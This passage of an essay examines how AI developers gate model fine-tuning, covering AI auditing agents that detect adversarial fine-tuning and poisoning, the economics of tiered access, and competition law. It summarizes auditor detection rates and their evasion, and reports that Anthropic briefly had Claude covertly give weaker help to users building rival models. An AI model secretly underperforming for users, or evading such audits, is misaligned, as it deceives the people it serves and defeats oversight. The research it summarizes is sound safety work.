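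This is why people who agree about all the experiments can still disagree about vetting. Nobody has a good estimate of H for the most serious harms. Anthropic concedes that it can't quantify the risk of AI helping individuals build weapons of mass destruction. H should include only the harm that a refusal prevents, which may be small if the applicant can do the same thing with an open-weight model. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the startup Thinking Machines had made generally available its service for training such models, including one with a trillion parameters.

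### Screening the job and the model

A developer can admit customers without vetting each one and check what they do instead. OpenAI tests every fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including harassment, illegal acts and violence, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. When a customer fine-tunes one of the OpenAI models it sells, Microsoft checks the training data before the job starts and the resulting model before the customer can deploy it. Both companies tell the customer which categories caused a failure. This helps honest customers fix their data, but it also gives information to anyone probing the system.

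These checks also produce false alarms. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that the service had rejected clean files as unsafe without an explanation. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer described a dataset that had passed OpenAI's tests and later failed them with the same settings. Forum complaints can't show how common such errors are, but they do show that screening fine-tuning jobs can also shut out honest customers. In the second case, though, the error didn't depend on the customer's standing with the company, and a reply said OpenAI had issued a fix.

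The best-documented attempt at something stronger is an AI auditor. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), Egler, Schulman and Carlini gave Claude Sonnet 4 a fine-tuning job's training data and access to the model before and after training. The auditor could read and summarize the data, question both models, run a standard set of harmful requests, adapt those requests to what it found in the data, and write code. It then scored the job's risk from 0 to 10.

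The researchers tested the auditor on eight harmful jobs and five harmless ones. They chose harmful jobs that basic moderation of the training data would miss, and all of the resulting models had got past OpenAI's existing defenses. The auditor examined every job 20 times with each set of tools, and the study covered more than 1,400 audits.

With the full set of tools and a threshold that allowed a 1% false-alarm rate, the auditor flagged harmful jobs in 56.2% of audits (about 90 of 160) and harmless ones in 1 of 100. It caught each of the eight at least some of the time. At the same false-alarm rate, reading individual training examples alone caught 23.1%, and the standard harmful requests alone caught 19.4%. The auditor did better when it could use what it found in the data to decide how to test the model.

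Avoiding false alarms was harder. When the researchers allowed none, the fully equipped auditor's detection rate fell to 6.2%. In another setup, ten auditors each examined the job but could only inspect the data and question the two models, and an eleventh reviewed their findings and transcripts. With no false alarms, this setup's detection rate was 49.4%, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same tools.

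The false-alarm rates are less precise than they look, because they come from repeated audits of just five harmless jobs, while a real service would see thousands of different ones. One of the five jobs trained a model on Kashmiri, and the resulting model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful or coherent. The auditor had found a real weakness in an honest job. A strict auditor might therefore be hardest on customers who work in languages that models handle badly.

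Egler and colleagues say that attackers could still often evade their auditor. They failed to distract it themselves but think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. But Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and a current model would probably be a better auditor. The researchers didn't use Claude Opus 4, a stronger model available at the time, because its safety filters kept it from examining some of the material.

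### Auditing since 2025

Later work has tested different auditing tools and reduced the cost of auditing, but it has not yet shown that a developer can rely on auditing alone. *AuditBench* (2026) compared tools on models with deliberately hidden behaviors. Tools that only prompt the model, with some supporting software, did best overall, which suggests that an outside auditor might not need the weights. But researchers had explicitly trained each behavior into these models, which may make the models easier to audit than real cases.

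Another approach is to compare a model's predictions before and after training to find out what changed. *Diff Mining* (2026) does this, and also describes earlier exercises, including one in which the auditing team correctly classified only one of five models.

*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (October 2026) tests a method for detecting harmful training from the changes to a model's weights. When harmful material made up 5% of the training targets, the method scored 0.995 at ranking harmful jobs above harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The fully equipped auditor from 2025 scored 0.811, but the two results aren't directly comparable because Egler and colleagues selected jobs that were hard to spot. The newer method also relies on comparisons with earlier training runs, so it could miss an attack that looks unlike any of them. Still, developers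 hold the weights of every model they fine-tune for customers, so they could start testing the method now.

Computing time is not much of an obstacle to auditing customized models. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) presents an audit for poisoning, meaning training examples that plant a fault in a model. Once the auditor has stored the base model's answers, each additional model takes about 13 minutes to audit on one Nvidia H100 chip. However, harmless fine-tuning can also raise this method's warning signal. Vetting customers may be useless against poisoning, because the customer can be the victim. In one test, the poisoned models did their intended task about as well as clean ones, so a company checking only the quality of its new model would not have noticed the poisoning.

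### Choosing between the customer and the job

We can apply the 2025 auditor's results to the invented example if we make the generous assumptions that each applicant submits one job, the laboratory rates hold in practice, and the auditor's mistakes are unrelated to those of the customer check.

| Policy | Harmful applicants who get through, of 10 | Honest applicants refused or blocked, of 9,990 |
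|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 10 | 0 |
| Admit everyone, audit each job | about 4.4 | about 100 |
| Check each customer | 1 | about 500 |
| Check each customer, audit each job | about 0.4 | about 595 |
| Invite 50 customers | 0 | 9,940 |

Auditing alone lets through more than four times as many harmful applicants as the customer check, but blocks only a fifth as many honest ones. Adding an audit to the customer check removes more than half of the remaining danger and leads to about 95 more refusals, while the invitation list removes all of it but leads to 9,440 more. Unless the possible harm is enormous, adding the audit is a much better choice than using the invitation list.

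Auditing has a serious weakness if customers can stay anonymous, because an attacker who is caught can try again. An attacker with a 44% chance of passing one audit would have an 82% chance of getting at least one of three customization jobs through, if the results were independent. The developer therefore needs to be able to link jobs to the person who submitted them and ban that person after the first one is caught. A modest identity check for every applicant would do this without an invitation list.

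Some customization jobs require the developer to judge the customer. A vaccine laboratory may need to train a model on data about dangerous viruses, and an attacker's training file could look exactly the same. Inspecting the data and the model can't tell the two apart, because they differ in who will use the trained model and how securely they will keep it. The developer therefore has to investigate the organization, as Anthropic does before it lifts filters for a user.

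For most other jobs, including the hospital group's, verifying identity and auditing well would address much of the safety concern while turning away far fewer customers. The exception is a model so capable that a single successful attack could be catastrophic. A detection rate of 56% is far too low for such a model. Until someone shows that the newer methods work against determined attackers, a developer has a reasonable safety argument for limiting its customization to a small group, or for not offering customization.

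## Are the tiers built for safety or for sales?

The publicly known conditions for restricted customization mostly look commercial. Microsoft admits customers to its tuning product for office software according to how many licenses they buy, and OpenAI's bespoke consulting reportedly starts at $10 million. OpenAI hasn't published its criteria for invitation-only GPT-5 training, nor has Amazon for Nova Forge, so outsiders can't tell how either company chooses customers. Signs of a safety motive are clearer in programs for using models than in programs for training them.

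### How fine-tuning earns money

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a provider that sells both the training and the use of one model to two competing firms, such as two makers of AI legal assistants. The provider sets a price for training data, p_F, and a price for use, p_I. Each firm chooses how much data to train on, V, and then sets its own price to consumers. Training on more data improves a firm's product and attracts more consumers, so the firm must buy more use from the provider.

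The provider's profit from each firm is p_I·d + p_F·V − c_F·V², where p_I is the price of use, d is consumer demand, p_F is the price of training, V is the amount of training data, and the last term is the cost of computing. If a firm trains on one more unit of data and consumer prices stay the same, the provider collects p_F for the training and p_I for one extra unit of demand, and pays about 2c_F·V for computing. The later revenue can be much larger than the training fee. Qian and colleagues quote old OpenAI prices of $6 per million tokens for training and $12 per million for use. At those prices, a customer would pay $60 once to train on 10 million tokens, then $12,000 a month to run a billion tokens a month through the tuned model.

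The economic model predicts that the provider always gains when its customers compete harder on quality. The customers buy more training, the provider charges more for it, and the customers' profits fall. So the provider has a reason to sell to both rivals instead of favoring one.

The model assumes that two identical customers face the same posted prices, that serving a customer has no fixed cost, and that training poses no danger, so it can't predict whom a provider would refuse. It does show that a provider usually gives up two streams of income when it refuses a customer who can pay. The provider could be refusing for safety or for commercial reasons that the model leaves out.

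### Why a seller might refuse small buyers anyway

One of these is the cost of staff. Software can take a self-serve order, but an individually negotiated one needs account managers, lawyers and often engineers. Suppose this work costs the provider $30,000 a year per customer, and the provider keeps 40 cents of each dollar in sales after computing costs. A customer must spend $75,000 a year for the provider to break even. The provider would lose about $23,000 on a startup that spends $5,000 on training and $1,000 a month on use, however trustworthy the startup is.

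Market segmentation, offering different groups of buyers different products or terms to earn more, can exclude small buyers even when serving them costs nothing. In another invented example, one large firm would pay up to $100,000 to train a provider's best model, and five small firms would pay up to $10,000 each. If the provider charges everyone the same price, it can earn $60,000 by selling to all six firms at $10,000 each, or $100,000 by selling only to the large firm, so it earns more by pricing out the small firms.

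The provider can do better still by letting customers train an older model too. Suppose training the older model is worth $8,000 to each small firm and $30,000 to the large one. The provider sells it for $8,000 and charges $78,000 for the best model, which is the most it can charge before the large firm prefers the older one. It earns $118,000. The small firms train the older model and the large firm trains the best one. This resembles the present market, although nothing in the example is dangerous.

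An approval process can also help a seller learn what each buyer would pay. The provider could then quote $100,000 to the large firm and $10,000 to each small one, and earn $150,000. But if negotiating a quote costs more than $10,000, the small firms drop out again.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, worked out the most profitable menu for a single seller of prompts, answers and fine-tuning. The seller can use contracts that combine a fixed fee with a price per token, and it charges heavier users higher markups. In the same economists' *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, the best contract commits the buyer to spending a set amount, which the buyer can divide among different kinds of tokens priced at cost. Segmentation can also be profitable when a provider sells only the use of its models. McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing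 Time, Not Just Tokens*, calculated that offering two levels of hardware speed would raise a provider's profit by 26–66% over the best single level.

None of this shows any company's motive. But tiers and minimum spends would make commercial sense even if fine-tuning were harmless, so their existence is not evidence of a safety motive.

### Five tests

A developer worried about misuse would base admission on who the applicant is, what it wants to train and how it will protect the resulting model. Spending is a poor substitute for that information, although a large customer may have better security staff and more to lose from a scandal.

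Conditions that get stricter as models grow more capable are consistent with both motives. A developer concerned about safety would tighten them, but so would one using tiers to segment the market, because the newest model is also the most valuable one to sell separately. It is more informative if the conditions don't get stricter, since a restriction that applies equally to weak and strong models probably has little to do with danger.

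**Would the developer admit a careful small applicant?** If no amount of care can make up for being small, the rule is probably commercial.

If a developer refuses an applicant without giving a reason, that is weak evidence about whether its tiers are built for safety or for sales, because the developer may not want to tell attackers how it caught them. It could still say that it refused on safety grounds without giving the details.

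**Do admitted customers face continuing checks?** Approval is weak evidence of what a customer will do six months later, so a developer concerned about safety would keep monitoring. Continued monitoring helps identify the motive for a tier only if its members face more checks than self-serve customers do.

The table applies the tests to the main customization offers, using what the companies have published or the press has reported.

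| Offer | Basis of admission | Stricter for stronger models? | Would it admit a careful firm of ten? | Safety reason for refusal? | Continuing checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI self-serve, during closure | Past use of the product | No, training of old models ends too | Only if it is already an active customer | No | Automated screening of jobs |
| GPT-5 at Microsoft | Invitation, criteria unpublished | Yes, o4-mini is open to all | Unknown | None published | Automated screening, as for other OpenAI models |
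| Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning (preview) | At least 5,000 licenses | No sign of it | No | No, the threshold is the reason | Mainly by the customer's own administrators |
| Amazon Nova Forge | Annual fee and approval, criteria unpublished | Partly, standard Nova is open to all | Only if it can pay | None published | Separate approval to loosen filters |
| OpenAI's bespoke consulting | Reported minimum of $10 million | Unknown | Only if it can pay | None reported | OpenAI's engineers work with the customer |

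### Where spending decides

Copilot Tuning, which lets an organization train the models behind Microsoft's office assistant on its own documents, is the clearest commercial case. During the public preview, Microsoft requires at least 5,000 Copilot licenses, which would cost $600,000 a year even at $10 per license per month. Tuning is normally on by default for every licensed user in an organization that meets the minimum, and organizations with fewer licenses don't see the settings. Customers in the earlier trial also needed a subscription to Copilot Studio, another Microsoft product, and had to confirm with their account team that they qualified.

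The product lets administrators limit tuning to chosen staff, approve individual requests, and block or delete a tuned assistant. But a firm of ten could use the same controls, so they don't explain the threshold. Microsoft may have wanted a few large customers to try an unfinished product, which would be a sensible reason for the threshold but not a safety reason. The company says that the requirements may change.

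The figure for OpenAI's consulting comes from *OpenAI Takes a Page From Palantir, Doubles Down on Consulting Services* (2025), a report by the technology news site The Information. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is charging at least $10 million per client*, OpenAI's engineers adapted models such as GPT-4o to a client's data and built applications around them. Clients included the US Department of Defense and Grab, a Southeast Asian technology company. This was customization, although it is unclear from the reports how much of the work changed a model's weights.

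OpenAI expanded this business in May 2026, when it launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which places its engineers inside client organizations, and agreed to buy the consulting firm Tomoro to staff it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the new company was aimed at large enterprises and valued at $14 billion, and that OpenAI had promised outside investors a return of at least 17.5%. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported that by July a second acquisition was set to bring the company to hundreds of embedded engineers. The launch announcement describes building and deploying AI systems, which a team can do without training a model, so this growth doesn't show that more customers have customization access. The new company also has no reported minimum.

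The high minimum is easy to explain, because a team of engineers working at a client's office for months is expensive. But it priced nearly every small firm out of the most personal route to a customized OpenAI model, no matter how good the firm's security was or how harmless its purpose.

### Where the motive is unclear

Microsoft's policy fits the safety explanation in one respect, because it lets anyone train the weaker o4-mini but requires an invitation to train GPT-5. The policy also fits two commercial explanations. GPT-5 probably needs more computing power to train, and Microsoft may want to ration that power. Invitations also let account teams offer something special to valued customers.

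Microsoft's guide still lists GPT-5 training as invitation-only, which counts slightly against the safety explanation. If Microsoft had restricted training because GPT-5 was unusually capable for its time, that reason should have weakened as other models caught up. But Microsoft may simply not have revisited the terms of an old model. The questions it asks applicants would be much better evidence than anything now public. The invitation is at least partly a safety measure if those questions concern security and purpose, but a sales program if they concern expected spending.

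Nova Forge's $100,000 annual fee doesn't measure risk, and help from Amazon's engineers costs extra, according to the news site Newsio. AWS also limits some training features to subscribers without explaining why, including the tools for building custom safety guardrails. Subscribers may need those tools more because they change the model more deeply, but withholding safety tools from everyone else looks more like product packaging than risk control.

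The fee also bought early access to Nova 2 Pro, a model that Amazon said did at least as well as GPT-5.1 in its tests. But the Nova team also has to approve each subscription. The team may be checking for dangerous projects, or checking that the customer has set up its machines and can pay the bill. A customer who is refused may not be able to tell which check it failed.

### Why OpenAI closed self-serve training

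*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes from the email in which OpenAI gave developers its reasons. OpenAI said that newer base models such as GPT-5.5 were "much better at following instructions and formats", that prompting was now "cheaper and faster", and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The quoted passages don't mention misuse or weakened safeguards.

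The timetable also suggests a product decision. OpenAI says it may retire models faster than usual when safety or compliance requires it, but it gave active fine-tuning customers eight months to keep training. In the same year, it announced the end of several other developer products, including its video-generation API, a tool for testing models and a tool for building AI agents. Both the long notice and the other closures are consistent with a company clearing out little-used products.

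Customers suspected other motives. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. A participant in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* thought OpenAI might bring fine-tuning back once it had computing power to spare. Both guesses are compatible with OpenAI's explanation, since a product with falling demand is an obvious cut when computing power is scarce.

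The claim that better models need less fine-tuning has some theoretical support. Bergemann and colleagues use a formula in which the value of a task grows with x^α·y^β·(b + z)^γ, where x and y are the amounts of input and output, b is how good the model is before fine-tuning, and z is the amount of fine-tuning. The exponents are positive and add up to less than 1, so each addition is worth less than the one before. At given prices, each customer therefore wants b + z to reach a certain target, and buys no fine-tuning if the base model already exceeds it.

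Suppose three customers have targets of 3, 5 and 20. When b is 2, they buy 1, 3 and 18 units of fine-tuning. When a better model raises b to 6, the first two buy none and the third buys 14. The provider loses two-thirds of its fine-tuning customers but only about a third of its volume.

In Sawers's article, Laurie Voss of the software company Arize described a similar split, arguing that a few companies, such as the coding firms Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever, while everyone else has moved to improving the prompts and tools around a model. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant, said that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both sellers and users. Voss and Abdullin both work in fields that benefit from this shift, and Tessl, which published the article and sells tools for coding agents, benefits too. Still, their account explains how a company could honestly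 see little demand for fine-tuning even though the remaining customers cared a great deal about it.

The formula treats a better base model and more training as interchangeable, but they often aren't. No general improvement would have taught a model GlobalFoundries' private code. There was also real demand for customization not long ago. By the spring of 2024, thousands of companies had trained hundreds of thousands of models through OpenAI's self-serve platform, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands fine tuning offering*. Google opened tuning of new Gemini models in October and November 2026, so presumably some customers wanted it.

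OpenAI's stated reason is therefore believable for many customers and wrong for some, but it is a commercial reason either way. OpenAI announced the Deployment Company four days after the closure notice, which raises the suspicion that it was moving customers to a more expensive service. ITPro reported that business customers already supplied 40% of OpenAI's revenue, so it had a strong incentive to concentrate on the largest. But the timing proves little without evidence that those customers received the kind of training that others lost.

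### What approval costs a small firm

Even a sincere safety check can favor large firms, because much of the cost of passing it doesn't depend on the applicant's size. A developer might ask for a security certificate, which requires an outside audit of how the applicant protects its data. The applicant's lawyers must also read the contract, and its managers must attend sales calls and answer questionnaires. Suppose all this costs $75,000. The table compares that invented figure with the costs already mentioned.

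| Cost | Per employee in a firm of 10 | Per employee in a firm of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate, legal review and negotiation ($75,000, invented) | $7,500 | $7.50 |
| One year of Nova Forge ($100,000) | $10,000 | $10 |
| OpenAI's reported consulting minimum ($10 million) | $1 million | $1,000 |
| Copilot Tuning's threshold (5,000 licenses) | 500 licenses | Half a license |

In practice a large firm has an even bigger advantage, because it often already has the certificate and the lawyers. For the firm of ten, the first application may take months of work from the people building its product. The small firm also risks more by applying, since it pays for the preparation whether or not the developer approves it. If its chance of approval is one in three, it should expect to spend $225,000 on preparation for each approval, unless it can reuse the paperwork elsewhere.

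Preparing training data is a fixed cost, as vetting is. Qian and colleagues cite a report that Thomson Reuters spent 4,000 hours preparing 30,000 legal questions to fine-tune its legal assistant. That is about two years of full-time work for one person, or a fifth of a ten-person firm's working hours in a year. Open admission would not remove this burden, so some small firms wouldn't fine-tune a frontier model even if every developer invited them. The number of small firms in a program is therefore a bad measure of how fairly it treats applicants.

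How a developer handles this burden helps show its motive, which the burden alone doesn't reveal. A company that wanted careful small customers could ask for the certificate only when a project involved dangerous material, accept one that another developer had already checked, or pay for part of the review. Microsoft's license threshold allows none of these measures.

### Where a safety motive shows

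The best example of a tier built for safety in a customization offer is the separate approval that AWS requires before it loosens the content filters on two Nova models. A company concerned about harm would require this, though Amazon may also be protecting its reputation. The two models are old, so the requirement isn't a sign that Amazon applies stricter rules to more capable ones.

Anthropic exempts some organizations that use its models from its usual filters. Its checks on these organizations concern risk, and a small laboratory could pass them. No developer has published conditions of that kind for a current customization tier.

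Companies probably have different reasons for the broadest restriction, the lack of public fine-tuning for their newest models. Anthropic's policy calls for a safety review before it offers fine-tuning access, so caution is plausibly part of its reason, though it hasn't said why it offers none. OpenAI has told customers that they no longer need fine-tuning. Google opened Gemini 3.8 Flash to tuning 11 weeks after releasing it, without vetting anyone, which looks like an ordinary product schedule. If it does the same with the Gemini 4 models in early 2027, safety will be a poor explanation for the delay.

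## Can a developer's choice of customers break competition law?

A developer's choice of customers can break competition law, but it rarely does. In the United States, courts let even a monopolist refuse to supply a rival, with few exceptions. European law gives a refused customer a better chance, but only against a dominant firm. No court appears to have ruled on a developer refusing to let a customer fine-tune a model, so a start-up suing over this would have to rely on cases from other industries, such as those about ski lifts, newspapers and heart monitors.

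### The American rule

Lawyers call a firm's decision not to supply a rival or customer a refusal to deal. Under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies, a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant has monopoly power in a defined market and that it gained or kept that power by shutting rivals out, rather than through a better product or luck. Having a monopoly isn't illegal in itself. Judge Michelle Friedland (2026) of the Ninth Circuit explained how courts apply this law to refusals in *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc*. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for the western states, including California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

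Courts start from a firm's right to choose whom it trades with. In *Trinko* (2004), a case about access to Verizon's telephone network, the US Supreme Court gave three reasons for protecting that right. If rivals can demand a share of whatever made a firm successful, both the firm and its rivals have less reason to invest. Courts would have to set the price and terms of sharing, which they do badly. Forcing competitors to negotiate may also help them collude. The second reason applies strongly to fine-tuning, because a judge would have to decide which training methods the developer must offer, how much computing power it must set aside and which safety checks it may keep.

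The Supreme Court made its one clear exception in *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, had long sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It demanded a bigger share of the proceeds and pulled out when the other owner said no. It then refused to sell the other owner tickets even at full retail price. The Court upheld a jury's verdict against the company because giving up presumably profitable business suggested it was willing to lose money to hurt a rival.

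OpenAI also ended a voluntary arrangement with paying customers when it closed self-serve fine-tuning. But it closed the service to everyone and told customers that demand was falling, so there is little sign that it gave up profits to hurt a competitor.

Some courts recognize another exception, for essential facilities, which are things that a monopolist controls and that rivals need in order to compete. In the Ninth Circuit, a plaintiff must show that a monopolist controls the facility, that a competitor can't reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist has refused access, and that giving access is feasible. The claim fails if the competitor can get the facility some other way. The Supreme Court has never endorsed this exception. Wong-Ervin, Sandford and colleagues, in *Antitrust Antidote*, call the Ninth Circuit's acceptance of it "troubling", since other courts have allowed only an exception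 like the one in *Aspen Skiing*. A refused start-up might therefore be unable to use this argument in other parts of the country. *Antitrust Antidote* also argues that determined rivals can often work around a missing technology, especially in fast-moving fields.

### The Apple Watch ruling

In 2017 AliveCor, a medical technology company, released an Apple Watch feature that warned users of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The feature relied on heart-rate data that Apple shared with app developers. In 2018 Apple switched to a new algorithm, stopped sharing data from the old one, and introduced its own feature for detecting irregular rhythms. AliveCor couldn't make its feature work with the new data and withdrew it in 2019.

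AliveCor lost without a trial despite having strong evidence. Apple had acknowledged in internal discussions that changing the algorithm could harm competitors' features, and on appeal it didn't dispute that it had monopoly power over such apps on its watch. But Apple's own feature used other data, which Apple also shared with app developers, so the data AliveCor wanted couldn't be essential for competing. AliveCor objected that the shared data allowed only a worse product, but the court held that a competitor has no right to whatever would make its product better.

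A start-up refused fine-tuning would therefore probably lose, as AliveCor did, if the developer's own product runs on a model that anyone can prompt, because the start-up already has the same input. It would have a better argument if the developer has specially trained the model for its own product and won't let rivals do the same. Even then, the start-up would have to show that it couldn't compete using prompts, document search or another company's model, and those work well for many tasks.

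### European law

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans the abuse of a dominant position. EU courts normally presume that a firm with at least half of a market is dominant. One of the treaty's examples of abuse is giving trading partners different conditions for equivalent transactions in a way that puts some at a competitive disadvantage. A start-up could therefore complain about unequal treatment as well as the refusal.

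The traditional test for a plain refusal is strict. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery service. The EU's Court of Justice held that a refusal would be abusive only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the smaller paper, it had no objective justification, and the paper couldn't do without the service.

The same court relaxed this test in 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for running phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to make the system work with an app for finding charging stations. The court held that when a dominant firm has opened a platform to outside companies, refusing access to an app can be abusive if access would make the app more attractive to consumers, even if the app could survive without it. The firm may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or integrity,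 or is technically impossible.

A developer that offers fine-tuning to some outside companies has arguably opened a platform in this sense. If courts extended the Android Auto ruling from compatibility to training, which is far from certain, a dominant developer could reduce its legal risk by closing its trusted-customer tier, because a developer that offers fine-tuning to nobody has not opened a platform. That would satisfy the law, but nobody would be better able to customize the model.

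The EU's Digital Markets Act adds duties for gatekeepers, very large companies whose services the European Commission has designated. The Act covers listed services, such as search engines, operating systems and cloud computing, and restricts gatekeepers from favoring their own products. In the Brookings Institution article *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) think these rules would suit AI models in principle, but they report that the Commission recently decided not to extend the Act to generative AI services. Google is already a gatekeeper for search and Android, but that status doesn't give its customers a right to train Gemini.

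### A start-up refused what a law firm gets

Imagine a developer that sells its own contract-review software. It lets a law firm with 3,000 lawyers fine-tune its newest model. A start-up with 12 employees, which sells competing contract-review software, asks to fine-tune the model too, at the same price and with equally good security. The developer lets the start-up prompt the model but not fine-tune it.

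The start-up must first define the market. If the market is all the models that a maker of legal software could build on, and the developer has 35% of it, the developer isn't a monopolist under US law and probably isn't dominant under EU law. The start-up would prefer to define the market as fine-tuning of this one model, which would give the developer 100%. Courts are wary of one-company markets, although AliveCor had one because Apple stopped contesting the definition. Wong-Ervin and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which two hospitals claimed that contracts with CVS pharmacies were a separate market. The court dismissed the case because the hospitals could sign with other pharmacies. The developer would similarly argue that the start-up can train Gemini 3.8 Flash or an open-weight model. The start-up would need tests showing that those models are much worse at reviewing contracts.

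The start-up must show harm to competition as well as to itself. In *OWN Your Hunger v. Rahal*, decided in New York in February 2026, the makers of David protein bars had bought the only producer of a plant-based fat substitute and cut off three other food companies that used it. Those companies lost at an early stage because they hadn't properly defined the markets for the foods they sold and hadn't alleged that production of the substitute would fall. If 20 companies sell contract-review software, losing one may make little difference to lawyers. The start-up would have a stronger case if it could show that the refusal left lawyers with higher prices or worse software.

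The start-up would also need an exception to the American rule. It never had fine-tuning access, so it can't complain that a profitable arrangement was abandoned, as the owner of the fourth mountain did. The essential-facilities argument depends on how the developer trained its own software.

The developer may say that it refused the start-up for safety. A US court might never examine this defense, because it would throw out the case first. In Europe the defense could decide the outcome. In 1991 an EU court rejected a similar defense from Hilti, a nail-gun maker that had made it harder for customers to use other companies' nails and said those nails were unsafe. The court answered that public authorities enforce product safety, and that a dominant firm may not act on its own to eliminate products it considers dangerous. An AI developer has better support than Hilti had, because the EU's code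 of practice lists vetting of API users as a safety measure. But the developer would still have to explain why training on contracts is safe for the law firm and dangerous for the start-up.

The one real difference between the law firm and the start-up is that the firm would use the trained model internally, while the start-up would sell it to many outside users, so any fault introduced in training would affect more people. That justifies testing the start-up's finished model more thoroughly, but it is a weak reason to refuse outright.

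On these facts the start-up would probably lose in the United States, and in the EU it would have a serious case only if the developer were dominant. Small changes to the facts could matter a lot.

| Change to the facts | Effect in the United States | Effect in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The start-up had trained the developer's models for three years before the developer launched its own legal software | Allows an argument from *Aspen Skiing* | Makes the refusal harder to justify |
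| The developer's software runs on an untrained model that anyone can prompt | Essential-facilities claim probably fails, as AliveCor's did | Less damaging if the Android Auto ruling applies to training |
| The developer admits law firms but refuses every maker of legal software | Much better evidence of harm to competition | The same, and better evidence of discrimination |
| Another developer lets customers train an equally good model | Claim probably fails | Claim probably fails, because the developer is unlikely to be dominant |

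### Cursor and OpenAI

The closest real dispute to *Aspen Skiing* was over the use of models rather than their customization. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, an AI coding tool, on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it didn't trust Elon Musk's businesses to respect its terms. It said that after Musk bought Twitter, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also had only a limited time after the sale to cancel its contract with Cursor, and it wanted to ensure that customers used its coming model, Astra, within its terms.

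OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, and the two companies' coding tools compete. But the refusal was milder than the one in Aspen. Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by connecting their own accounts at standard prices (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Cursor also had alternatives. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI handled only 5% of its AI traffic (Hart, 2026, *Cursor OpenAI termination ends IDE support November 12*), and it was already offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI business (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). A court would have struggled to call OpenAI's models essential to Cursor when 95% of its AI traffic went to other models.

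OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and abandoned the cutoff on December 2. The new agreement strengthens protections around how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their output. It also expands access to Astra models for developers and businesses, as Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) reported. (SpaceX has renamed the tool Grok Build.) So the two companies agreed on contract terms and technical measures that met OpenAI's concern without cutting off access. A start-up in a similar dispute could cite this as proof that a developer has alternatives to refusal, but the start-up would probably lack SpaceX's bargaining power.

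### Anthropic and users who build rival models

Anthropic's dispute in June 2026 was also about use. When it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, it said the model would give less effective help to users who seemed to be developing frontier language models, and that those users wouldn't know (original wording quoted in Willison, 2026). Its methods included altering users' prompts and adjusting the model. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

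Researchers were furious. Anthropic was retreating by June 11, Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, but it gave up only the secrecy. Fable now visibly routes flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and software developers get a stated reason for each refusal, according to an Anthropic announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

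Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a safety reason for the limit, a concern that Claude could speed up other developers' work on powerful systems that lack comparable safeguards. The limit targets work such as designing AI chips or building the software for large training runs. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. On this reasoning, the dangerous customers are Anthropic's competitors, so looking at whom the rule affects can't separate the safety motive from the commercial one. Mowshowitz thinks the restriction would be legitimate even if part of the motive was competitive, and that is probably right under US law when the developer refuses openly.

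Secretly weakening answers was worse for competition than openly refusing service, because a customer who doesn't know about the weakening may blame its own engineers instead of complaining or buying from someone else. Customers might also have been able to complain of deception, which doesn't depend on Anthropic having a monopoly.

### A duty not to discriminate

Ramzanali and Wheeler want stricter rules than competition law provides. They argue that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply what amounts to infrastructure and increasingly compete with their own customers. Payments for access to AI models passed $37 billion in 2025, three times the previous year's total. In one class at Y Combinator, a program for start-ups, nine in ten companies had built their business around AI, and nearly all of them depended on the same three suppliers.

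Ramzanali and Wheeler's main example is another dispute over use. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf after reports that OpenAI might buy it, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to keep selling to a company in that position. Ramzanali and Wheeler would ban such cutoffs, along with unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service, and the use of customers' data to copy their products. Governments once put similar duties on railroads and telephone companies.

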